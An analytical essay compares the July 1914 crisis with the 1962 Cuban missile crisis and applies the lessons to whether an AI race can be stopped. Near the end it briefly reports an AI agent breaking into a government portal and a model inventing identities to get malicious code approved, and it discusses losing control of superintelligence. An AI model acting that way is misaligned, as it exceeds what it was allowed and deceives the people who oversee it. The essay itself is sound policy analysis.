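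The Joint Chiefs expected a strike to end in an invasion. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba, not the 10,000 he had believed, and that they had short-range nuclear weapons. He put the chance that an invasion would have started a nuclear war at 99 per cent. In *The Missiles of 1962*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) remarks that McNamara liked numerical precision even where none existed.

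On 19 October Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that an attack on Cuba could provoke a Soviet move against Berlin, and then a general nuclear war. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, answered, "We don't have any choice except direct military action." The Nation describes the meeting in its review of Martin Sherwin's history of the crisis, *Gambling with Armageddon*.

George thinks Kennedy's view of Khrushchev was decisive. According to Robert Kennedy, the president believed from the start that Khrushchev was a rational man who would change his position if he had enough time and saw enough determination. Those who still wanted an air strike apparently doubted that a blockade could make Khrushchev retreat, and a president who shared their doubts would have had little reason to try one. But McNamara and several others also supported the blockade, so the decision to impose it depended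 less on Kennedy personally than his two decisions on 27 October did.

Kennedy had also limited his own options. On 4 and 13 September he publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive weapons in Cuba, partly to calm his critics at home, and he thought Khrushchev was very unlikely to do so. According to Katzenstein, Sorensen later said that if Kennedy had known about the forty missiles, he might have drawn the line at a hundred. An explanation based on leaders' choices has to include choices like these warnings, which made the crisis harder to avoid. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), Schwarz quotes Stern's conclusion that Kennedy and his administration "bore a substantial share of the responsibility" for the onset of the crisis. George and colleagues put more weight on the danger of leaving the missiles in place, because Khrushchev could have used them to press his demands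 over Berlin.

Stern's list of the advice Kennedy rejected includes destroying an anti-aircraft site immediately if a U-2 was shot down. When one was shot down on 27 October, another president could have retaliated without being reckless, by letting a prepared plan go ahead. Of the four decisions, reversing this one would have required the smallest change to history.

The effect of a reprisal is harder to guess. According to his son Sergei, Khrushchev said, "Everything is hanging by a thread as it is," and was furious with the officer who had fired. A reprisal would probably have killed Soviet soldiers. It might have frightened Khrushchev into settling faster, or made it impossible for him to settle without looking beaten. The Soviet officers in Cuba, who had already fired without permission, might have fired again.

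The journalist Fred Kaplan told WNYC Studios, in *Missile Crisis Memories*, that everyone in the room except Kennedy wanted to bomb the missiles in Cuba rather than accept the missile trade. Several advisers, including McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, admitted in *Time* magazine in 1982 that the accepted story of the crisis was false. Kaplan exaggerates a little, since a few advisers helped to arrange the secret offer and Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had been urging negotiation. But Kennedy's willingness to trade was unusual, and congressional elections were days away. A president more worried about looking weak could plausibly have refused.

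Khrushchev might have accepted without the trade, because his letter of 26 October had asked only for a promise not to invade. But the next morning he also demanded that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey, and the Americans planned to bomb within two or three days. Without the offer on Turkey, the two sides could have run out of time while still arguing about terms.

Kennedy had another plan ready in case Khrushchev refused. Under the "Cordier ploy", the United Nations would appear to propose trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, and Kennedy would publicly accept. George says nobody knows whether Kennedy would have ordered even an air strike if Khrushchev had held out. The plan supports George's caution more than Glaeser's view that an invasion was likely, because it shows that Kennedy was prepared to accept more political damage before attacking.

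### How much of 1914 was coincidence

The archduke whose murder began the 1914 crisis was the man in Vienna most likely to argue against war. Lebow builds much of his case on this irony. In his chapter in Goertz and Levy, he argues that the war needed three chains of events to come together, and then a catalyst.

- Germany faced a war on two fronts, and its generals thought they would soon be unable to defeat one enemy at a time.
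- Austria-Hungary felt threatened from outside and within by events in the Balkans. Lebow traces these partly to Italy's seizure of Tripoli in 1911, which weakened the Ottoman Empire and encouraged the Balkan states to attack it.
- Russia had suffered a lost war, a revolution and the humiliation of 1909, and its leaders were afraid of retreating again.

Each chain led to a sudden change in how a government saw its situation, in Russia after 1909 and in Vienna and Berlin in 1913–14. Lebow compares the result to a house fire that needs a candle on a window sill, a draught, a dead battery in the smoke alarm and owners out for the evening. He thinks that if the changes in Vienna and Berlin had come even two years apart, Austria-Hungary would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or Germany would have been less willing to encourage it.

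The three chains were less separate than this suggests. Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia both humiliated Russia and embittered Serbia, and Lebow himself names the murders as the catalyst for the changes in both Vienna and Berlin. Suppose each government had a one in four chance of being ready to risk war in a given year. If the chances were independent, the probability that all three would be ready in the same year would be one in 64. If Vienna and Berlin always changed together, it would be one in 16, which is four times higher but still low.

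Lebow's argument is stronger when it comes to the murders. On the morning of 28 June, one of Princip's accomplices threw a bomb at the archduke's car. It rolled off the folded roof and exploded under the car behind. Franz Ferdinand insisted on visiting a wounded officer in hospital, so his hosts planned a safer route, straight along the river at high speed. The leading car took a wrong turn. The archduke's driver began to follow, then stopped to back up, a few feet from Princip. If the procession had kept to its route, the archduke would probably have left Sarajevo alive. Lebow calls a change this small a "minimal rewrite".

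Lebow argues that the war would not have happened without these murders, because they had six effects. The murders made leaders in Vienna feel that they had to respond forcefully, and they shocked both emperors. They removed the chief spokesman for peace and may have persuaded Bethmann Hollweg to take a risk he had always refused. They also helped him win the support of Germany's socialists, without which he would not have gone to war. Finally, they allowed him and the Kaiser to move towards war in small steps while believing that other governments were to blame.

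In a variation that Lebow takes from Samuel Williamson, Princip kills Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, instead of the archduke. Potiorek wanted war with Serbia. Franz Ferdinand would have been angry but would still have opposed war, because he expected Russia to fight and wanted peace in which to reform the empire. Together with Tisza, usually his enemy, he could have swayed Berchtold and the emperor. This neatly tests the archduke's influence, but it fails the rule about interconnection. The murder of a governor would also have caused less outrage than the murder of an heir to the throne, so we could not tell which difference had kept the peace.

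Lebow thinks the danger might have passed if the archduke had lived. By 1917 Russia's new railways would have made the German war plan unworkable, and the generals might then have turned to defence. Levy answers that German leaders would have found another pretext before then.

Lebow replies that leaders cannot always find a usable pretext when they want one. In 1965, after an attack on American advisers at Pleiku in Vietnam, McGeorge Bundy urged President Johnson to begin bombing the North. He later compared such incidents to streetcars, meaning that another would soon arrive. Germany in 1914 could not count on another pretext arriving. In February 1913 Moltke had advised Conrad not to attack Serbia, because the German public would not support a war that Austria-Hungary had provoked.

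Lebow's claim that there would have been no war in the summer of 1914 is much better supported than his suggestion that there might have been none at all, which requires several further steps, each making it less probable. But Levy's alternative also requires several steps, since Germany would have had to find a new pretext, the Kaiser and chancellor would have had to act on it, and Vienna would have had to go along. Levy accepts that the July Crisis might have ended differently if other people had been in power at the start of that month. This is enough to reject the strong structural claim about the crisis itself, though not about the years that might have followed.

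### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

In February 1962, eight months before the missile crisis, Barbara Tuchman published *The Guns of August*, a bestselling history of how the First World War began, which Kennedy read. In the best-known story, he told his brother during the crisis that he would not follow a course that let anyone write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. *The Dramatist*, published by the National Endowment for the Humanities, gives a fuller version, in which he wanted any later writers to understand that "we made every effort to find peace".

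That story comes from a weak source, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days*. In another History News Network article, Stern uses the tapes to argue that the memoir is not a reliable account of the ExComm's meetings. A private remark between the brothers could still be genuine, but the recordings of those meetings cannot confirm it.

Other people also remembered Kennedy's interest in the book. A Library of America essay quotes General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalling that Kennedy often cited Tuchman as evidence that generals tend to offer a single solution, which leaves political leaders to choose between doing nothing and carrying out an inflexible war plan. Taylor is a fairly good witness, because the lesson criticized generals like him. Sorensen remembered that Kennedy liked to repeat an exchange between two German chancellors, in which one asked how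 the war had come about and his successor answered, "Ah, if only one knew."

These are all recollections published after Kennedy's death. A remark on the tapes or a note from October 1962 would be better evidence, but the Library of America cites neither. Some details of the legend also don't fit together well. The Los Angeles Times, in *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?*, reports that Kennedy had copies of the book sent to American military bases around the world. In the Library of America's essay, he only wishes he could send one to every naval officer, and adds that "they probably wouldn't read it."

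It is therefore reasonable to believe that Kennedy read Tuchman's book and talked about it, but much harder to show that it changed a decision. Allison (2014), in *Just How Likely Is Another World War?*, says that Kennedy adjusted his inclinations at several points to avoid the mistakes of 1914. To confirm that, we would need to know what he would have done without the book. He had shown similar caution before Tuchman published it. In October 1961, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in Berlin, and he and Khrushchev arranged within hours to end the confrontation.

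If the memory of 1914 did influence Kennedy, the First World War helped keep the peace in 1962, and the two crises are not independent cases. Taylor had heard Kennedy explain the lesson of 1914 and still recommended an attack, so the same history affected the two men differently. This counts against a reply that a defender of the strong structural claim might make, that the lesson was part of the situation because it was available to any leader in 1962.

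The lesson itself was doubtful. Tuchman described leaders who stumbled into war through error, but historians have since put much more weight on deliberate risks taken in Vienna and Berlin. A president who had read Fritz Fischer instead might have concluded that an aggressor was testing him and that he should threaten war early. Tuchman's version probably encouraged restraint when restraint was useful. Part of her account is also correct, since the German plan left no pause between mobilization and attack.

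Another questionable belief pushed Kennedy the other way, toward firmness. According to Lebow, Kennedy thought that Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted Kennedy's resolve, and that only a firm response would prevent a worse challenge in Berlin. Lebow says later Soviet evidence points to Khrushchev having kept the shipments secret because he thought Kennedy was resolute enough to invade Cuba and to stop any ship carrying missiles there. Dixit and colleagues still hold that Khrushchev had a low opinion of Kennedy, so the question is open. American officials went on believing that more firmness would have prevented the crisis, and Lebow thinks this belief helped lead them into Vietnam.

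### Skill or luck

Early accounts gave Kennedy nearly all the credit for avoiding war. His biographer Arthur Schlesinger praised his "brilliantly controlled" crisis management, a phrase the National Security Archive (2024) quotes as an example of the myths that documents later overturned. Michael Dobbs, a historian of the crisis, writes for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that Kennedy was often only dimly aware of what was happening outside Washington. McNamara eventually said that both sides had avoided war because they "absolutely lucked out" (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in war*).

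People who call the outcome lucky mean different things. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, attributed the result to "plain dumb luck". He meant that the blockade was too weak to work and that Kennedy was fortunate when Khrushchev gave way. Martin Sherwin uses similar words to mean that an attack like the one Acheson wanted could have destroyed much of the world.

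Sherwin thinks the right people were in place by chance. He thinks Stevenson's presence at several White House meetings kept Kennedy from giving in to his generals. He also argues that the world escaped nuclear war because the Soviet navy happened to assign Vasily Arkhipov to the submarine B-59, where he calmed the captain.

Stevenson is a poor example of luck, since Kennedy chose to listen to him. Arkhipov is a better one, because neither leader knew he was there. Even so, Sherwin's conclusion about B-59 requires that, without Arkhipov, the captain would have fired, the torpedo would have done serious damage, Kennedy would have answered with nuclear weapons, and the exchange would have spread. If each of these four steps had an even chance, the probability of all four was about 6 per cent, which is an appalling risk from one submarine but far from a certainty.

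The lawyer Theodore Voorhees takes the opposite view in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*. He argues that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev ever intended to start a nuclear war and that much of their threatening language was posturing. Both could overrule their advisers, ignore their allies and settle at once, as they had at Checkpoint Charlie. Khrushchev also knew how large the American nuclear lead was. In Voorhees's view, the horror of nuclear war "virtually guaranteed" a quick settlement.

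Stern, who helped Voorhees find a publisher, accepts in a History News Network review, *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020), that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war. But he objects that Voorhees overestimates how far Moscow could control an operation more than 6,000 miles away. The Soviet embassy in Washington had no direct telephone or radio link to the Kremlin. It sent coded messages by Western Union telegram, which could take eight to twelve hours, and the bicycle couriers who collected them sometimes stopped for a snack or to flirt. In Cuba, at least one base commander moved nuclear warheads to his missile site without Moscow's permission.

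Voorhees is persuasive about what the two leaders wanted. Khrushchev was looking for terms by 25 October, and Kennedy's fallback plan suggests he would have conceded more than he did to get a settlement. But although both leaders wanted to avoid war, they could not stop a frightened captain or recall a lost plane. Voorhees assumes that the captain of B-59 knew the American signals for surfacing, but the explanation of them probably never reached him.

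In *Remembering the Cuban missile crisis, with humility*, Benoît Pelopidas argues that the leaders of 1962 were overconfident about what they knew and about whether that knowledge was enough to manage a nuclear crisis. He worries about the effect of such confidence on later governments, because people who commemorate the crisis as a lesson already learned may repeat the mistake. *The unbearable lightness of luck* extends the argument to nuclear crises in general, with France as a particularly clear case of overconfidence.

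### Katzenstein's account

Katzenstein tries to explain how choice and accident worked together. He separates *risk*, where people can assign sensible probabilities to outcomes, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot and may not even know what outcomes are possible. The economist and brinkmanship theorist Thomas Schelling was delighted when the crisis began. He expected a humiliating Soviet defeat and could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious.

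Katzenstein thinks the usual theories don't explain how the leaders behaved. If they had coolly compared their forces, the large American advantage should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and made Kennedy bolder about destroying them. If fear and exhaustion had made them irrational, one of them should have lashed out. Katzenstein follows the psychologist James Blight, who argues that at the worst moments the leaders stopped calculating the probability of nuclear war and became terrified that it was possible at all. Each then began to see accidental war as the enemy, rather than the other man.

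Organizational failure gave them good reason to be afraid. Katzenstein draws on Scott Sagan's research into false alarms and lapses in the American nuclear forces, and on the international relations scholar Jairus Grove, who describes Kennedy as "more like a mascot than a quarterback". A president depends on thousands of people and machines to carry out an order. Katzenstein argues that Kennedy, unlike several of his advisers, understood how little he controlled and was cautious as a result. He delayed and kept his options open.

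Katzenstein's account is useful because it treats leadership and luck as compatible explanations. Kennedy's skill lay partly in not relying on being able to control events. But the account would need to explain when fear makes leaders cautious and when it makes them strike first, because fear led Kennedy and Khrushchev to compromise, while in July 1914 fear of Russia helped push German leaders towards war. The obvious explanation for the difference is nuclear weapons, which are a structural cause.

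### Why one peaceful outcome proves so little

If Voorhees is right that the chance of war in October 1962 was 1 per cent, peace was 99 per cent likely. Peace was still 60 per cent likely if the chance of war was 40 per cent, which is closer to the spirit of Sherwin's account. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should, after learning that the crisis ended peacefully, give Voorhees's a probability of only 62 per cent.

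Even a longer record is limited evidence of how likely nuclear war is. Katzenstein cites the forecaster Nate Silver's assumption that the chance of a large nuclear war is about 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, the probability of eighty years without one is about 76 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, nearly three times the risk, it is still 45 per cent.

Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy specialists when a peaceful end to the missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. The two questions are logically the same, but the specialists thought the outcome had stayed open longer when asked about the violent endings.

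A better approach is to break the danger into stages. Hellman's *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* divides the path to a nuclear war over Cuba into four: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. The world went through the first two stages in 1962, and the peaceful outcome shows only that it did not complete the other two. To learn how close it came, researchers have to study each incident and find out what stopped it from going further.

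Some of the evidence from October 1962 points to skill. Kennedy cancelled the reprisal for the lost U-2 because he feared where it would lead, and he would probably have done the same on another day. Arkhipov's posting to B-59 seems more a matter of luck. Kennedy's refusal to invade involved both. He was right that an invasion could lead to nuclear war, but he did not know about the short-range weapons that made it so likely.

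Leaders can also rely less on luck by ending a crisis sooner. If each day of the public crisis carried a 2 per cent chance of an accident that led to war, the total risk over the six days from Kennedy's speech to Khrushchev's acceptance was about 11 per cent. Two more weeks of bargaining would have raised it to about 33 per cent. Kennedy's offer to remove the missiles from Turkey may have shortened the crisis by some of those days.

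## What the comparison implies for the claim that an AI race cannot be escaped

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missile crisis within days, but the arms race behind it went on for another quarter of a century. People who apply the history of 1914 and 1962 to artificial intelligence (AI) are often more interested in the arms race than the crisis. An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build more capable AI first. The *inescapability claim* is that competitive pressure forces every party to keep racing, whatever its leaders want.

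### How people put the claim

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come close to stating outright that an AI race cannot be escaped. They write that governments see AI as a means to military dominance, which feeds a "bitter race", and that voluntary pauses by companies "cannot change this reality".

Most other statements are about the need to win. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes several. In May 2026 President Donald Trump put off an order on voluntary safety reviews because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would be "game over" if the country failed to win in AI. The AI company Anthropic called it "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. By September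 Trump was writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

A government that wants to win may still be able to stop. To get from these statements to the inescapability claim takes an argument, which could run like this:

1. Whoever first builds AI far more capable than today's will gain a large and perhaps decisive advantage.
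2. If one party slows down, its rivals will carry on.
3. No agreement can change this, because nobody can check whether rivals are keeping it or force them to.
4. A party that slows down alone will therefore lose the race without making anyone safer.
5. Leaders who understand this will keep racing, and leaders who don't will lose influence to those who do.

If all five premises hold, the race continues no matter who is in charge, which is the strong structural claim applied to AI. The weak version, that competition makes restraint less likely, requires much less to be true and is hard to dispute.

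### The railways of 1914 as a model

The structural view of AI owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). At the time, analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as a criminal using a new tool or a machine malfunctioning. *Thinking About Risks From AI* added a third category, in which a technology creates danger by changing everyone's incentives, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Its example was the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking schedules are supposed to have forced governments into early, all-or-nothing mobilizations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

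They wrote that "in many situations the level of risk would basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

This is weaker than the inescapability claim, because "many situations" leaves room for exceptions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also drew the opposite practical conclusion, that if the danger comes from incentives everyone shares, governments should change those incentives together. As examples of rivals doing so, they gave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

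July 1914 is also a doubtful example of one agent's behaviour making no difference, since Germany could probably have stopped Austria-Hungary as late as 30 July.

### A crisis and a race

The comparison of 1914 with 1962 concerns whether a crisis turns into a war. In a crisis, a few leaders make decisions over days or weeks, and in October 1962 two leaders could end the crisis by agreeing on terms. An AI race involves years of investment by many companies and governments, so an exchange of letters between two leaders could not end it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.

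The comparison also concerns whether a crisis leads to war, whereas the claim about AI concerns whether rivals can stop racing. Great powers were competing in arms before both crises. Russia was enlarging its army before July 1914, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to narrow the American lead. The peaceful end of the 1962 crisis shows that such competition need not lead to war, but not that rivals can stop competing.

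Premise 5 is also more plausible for a race than for a crisis. A chief executive who slows down can lose investors and staff, and eventually be replaced by somebody more willing to hurry. Nobody could have replaced Kennedy in that way between 16 and 28 October. But a race also leaves time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and time for small yearly risks to add up, as they do over repeated crises.

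The word "race" may mislead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds broad agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a particular weapon.

### Arms control after the missile crisis

The years after 1962 are more relevant to AI than the crisis itself, because the United States and the Soviet Union then tried to limit their competition. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which removed some of the delays that had made the crisis so dangerous. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These two agreements, reached within ten months of the crisis, are good evidence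 that bitter rivals can sometimes restrain themselves.

Neither agreement did much to slow the build-up. The treaty permitted underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. The Soviet Union had 44 intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 ten years later, while the American number rose from 156 to just over 1,000. According to Ferguson, the superpowers did not agree to limit such weapons until the 1970s because Soviet leaders were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. Their retreat over Cuba probably gave them one more reason to catch up.

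The two sides banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. American instruments could detect a Soviet explosion in the atmosphere, but telling a small underground test from an earthquake seemed to require inspectors on Soviet soil. The governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

This record doesn't settle how much leaders mattered. Kennedy died less than four months after the signing, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, so the two men who had been through the crisis had little time to go further. A defender of the structural view can answer that their successors faced the same pressures and kept building weapons.

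### Does the situation reward racing?

Premises 2 and 4 assume that racing is in each party's interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace points out that people can race even when it isn't. Chess champions, for example, may compete fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Grace also compares the AI race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city in that position has no good reason to want a bigger horse just because another city is bringing one in.

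Grace had illustrated the point with numbers in an earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players each own ten units and choose whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

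She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. Her own example uses a 50 per cent chance, and the table applies the same rules to two other values.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Rival holds back: value of building, of holding back | Rival builds: value of building, of holding back | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7, 0 | −2, −10 | Build in either case |
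| 50% | −1, 0 | −6, −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10, 0 | −10.5, −10 | Hold back in either case |

If the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, each player does better to build, whatever the other does, and if it is above 90 per cent, each does better not to build. Between those figures, each player's best choice is to do what the other does.

Grace stresses that these numbers are invented, and human extinction would presumably be far worse than losing to a rival. If each player loses 100 units in the disaster instead of 10, building against a rival who holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds about 8 per cent. But building against a rival who builds remains worthwhile up to 90 per cent, because the disaster threatens a player who holds back as much as one who builds. A greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes a mutual agreement more attractive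 without giving either side much reason to stop alone. This result depends on the assumption that a second project adds no danger of its own.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, has the structure of the middle row, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so it can be the better choice even if the rival will probably race.

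The argument depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If it were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again and no amount of trust would help. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and Katzke and Futerman use that belief to defend the low value. If it is true, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The advantage would also require an extremely fast leap in ability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. And the few people who did control it would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies.

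This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts premise 1 in its extreme form. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains. On that view, a country could benefit from being ahead without facing any of these dangers in full, and it could well do better by racing alone than under mutual restraint.

### The best case that restraint would fail

A sceptic can grant that both sides would prefer mutual restraint and still doubt that they could reach it. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build it. If they don't, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will build it, even though they know it could end in human extinction. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced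 the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

AI is also hard to inspect. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who ask why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is hardest when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike and both are used everywhere. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed.

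They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. But they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could remove this advantage. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. An inspection system might then work for some years but fail when it was most needed.

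Past cheating also supports the sceptic. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost twenty years.

If restraint is likely to fail, a cautious country may do better to lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could give up part of a comfortable lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment. Anthropic wants to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Some modelling that Hatz reviews also supports seeking a lead, because in it closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

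The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the leader being willing to use up its lead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would share human aims. Trying to build a lead also gives the rival a reason to hurry, which makes the lead harder to keep.

Grace's essay adds a different kind of evidence against the sceptics by listing valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Genetic researchers paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on guidelines. Scientists in many countries have not pursued human cloning, even though no treaty binds them all. These cases show that profit and curiosity don't make every technology inevitable. They are less reassuring about military competition, because countries that declined to clone people did not expect this to put them at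 risk of military defeat.

Premise 3 therefore looks strong for AI in general but weaker for the largest projects, at least while they need data centres too big to hide. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish such projects from civilian work. I am less sure, since the companies closest to superintelligence are trying to reach it by improving the same models they sell to the public.

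The premise is weakest for companies within one country, because a government can bind all of them by law without trusting anyone abroad. Ferguson lists American precedents in securities, aviation and nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute. In AI, companies and officials have resisted such rules partly by pointing to China, so the domestic race is harder to regulate while the international one continues.

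### Whether leaders can see the danger

Nye thought the crystal-ball effect had restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. That effect depended on evidence of what nuclear weapons do, which both leaders had from Hiroshima and hundreds of tests. No comparable event has shown what would happen if a superintelligence escaped human control, and experts disagree about how likely such an escape is. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the possibility as science fiction.

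There were a few smaller warnings in 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal and an Anthropic model that invented identities to get malicious code approved. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in public protest, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for stricter regulation. Trump at first dismissed the fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Both governments softened their language within weeks.

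If leaders came to believe in the danger, that belief could restrain an AI race more than fear of nuclear war restrained the Cold War arms race. Nuclear weapons do most of their harm when somebody uses them, so a government could dread nuclear war and still go on building missiles. With superintelligence, building and running the system could itself cause the disaster. A government that took this seriously would have a selfish reason to slow its own project.

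Even a clear view of the danger might not be enough to make officials hold back. The Joint Chiefs understood nuclear war as well as Kennedy did and still recommended an attack on Cuba. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

### Deterrence, détente or shared research

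Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race to superintelligence: the country that starts it may lose, the competition may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. The danger of war most resembles 1914. Governments can count a rival's missiles but not the abilities of its AI, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A government that saw its rival pulling ahead might decide to strike while it still could.

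Ferguson fears that this could happen over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He thinks Xi Jinping could reason that the longer China waits, the greater the risk of an American cyberattack. German leaders had the same motive for preventive war in 1914. In both cases, it justifies striking early only if the feared attack is likely to come anyway.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of attack will keep the peace. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness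 about what happens inside them.

Their proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race cannot be escaped. If the threat of sabotage can deter states from trying to win outright, the most dangerous part of the race can be stopped. It is uncertain whether the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. The missile crisis also suggests that a state could mistake an ordinary data centre failure for an attack, since accidents and local decisions in October 1962 looked deliberate to the other side.

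Ferguson proposes détente, a negotiated easing of tension, based on an agreement to control AI. He wants the United States and China to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found serious flaws in widely used software. Soviet leaders put off such talks until they had caught up, but he thinks China needs them now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt this. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. According to research that Hatz summarizes, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. China might well take the same view of an agreement that froze the American lead in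 AI. Ferguson's plan also deals mainly with the spread of dangerous models to others, and the similar agreement on nuclear weapons did not stop the superpowers from enlarging their own arsenals.

Rendall and colleagues favour international work on safety but add that a country could usefully share its safety research even if no one reciprocated. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

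This proposal makes sense even if the race can't be stopped. It gets some support from a model in Grace's essay, in which a player facing a reckless rival can do best by working only on safety when one side's safety work carries over to the other at half strength. But Hatz reports one study which found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because it could expose secrets. Another found that safety work can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

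### What each explanation would recommend

If structure matters most, replacing one leader or company will achieve little, and the remedy is to change everyone's incentives. Inspections would help by making restraint less risky, as would an arrangement that made coming second less damaging. *Chips for Peace*, a proposal in Hatz's review, would have its members regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not join.

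If organizations matter most, leaders need steps they can reverse and enough time to check what is happening. The German war plan had no pause between mobilization and attack. A programme in which AI systems improved their successors faster than people could test them would have the same fault. Companies could build in pauses for outside testing.

Somebody also has to supervise the work, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate with a fatal crash in 2018. An Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' systems. Supervision of the most advanced AI was still limited in mid-2026. In June, Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson puts the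 budget of the federal centre responsible for AI standards at $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a leading company can earn.

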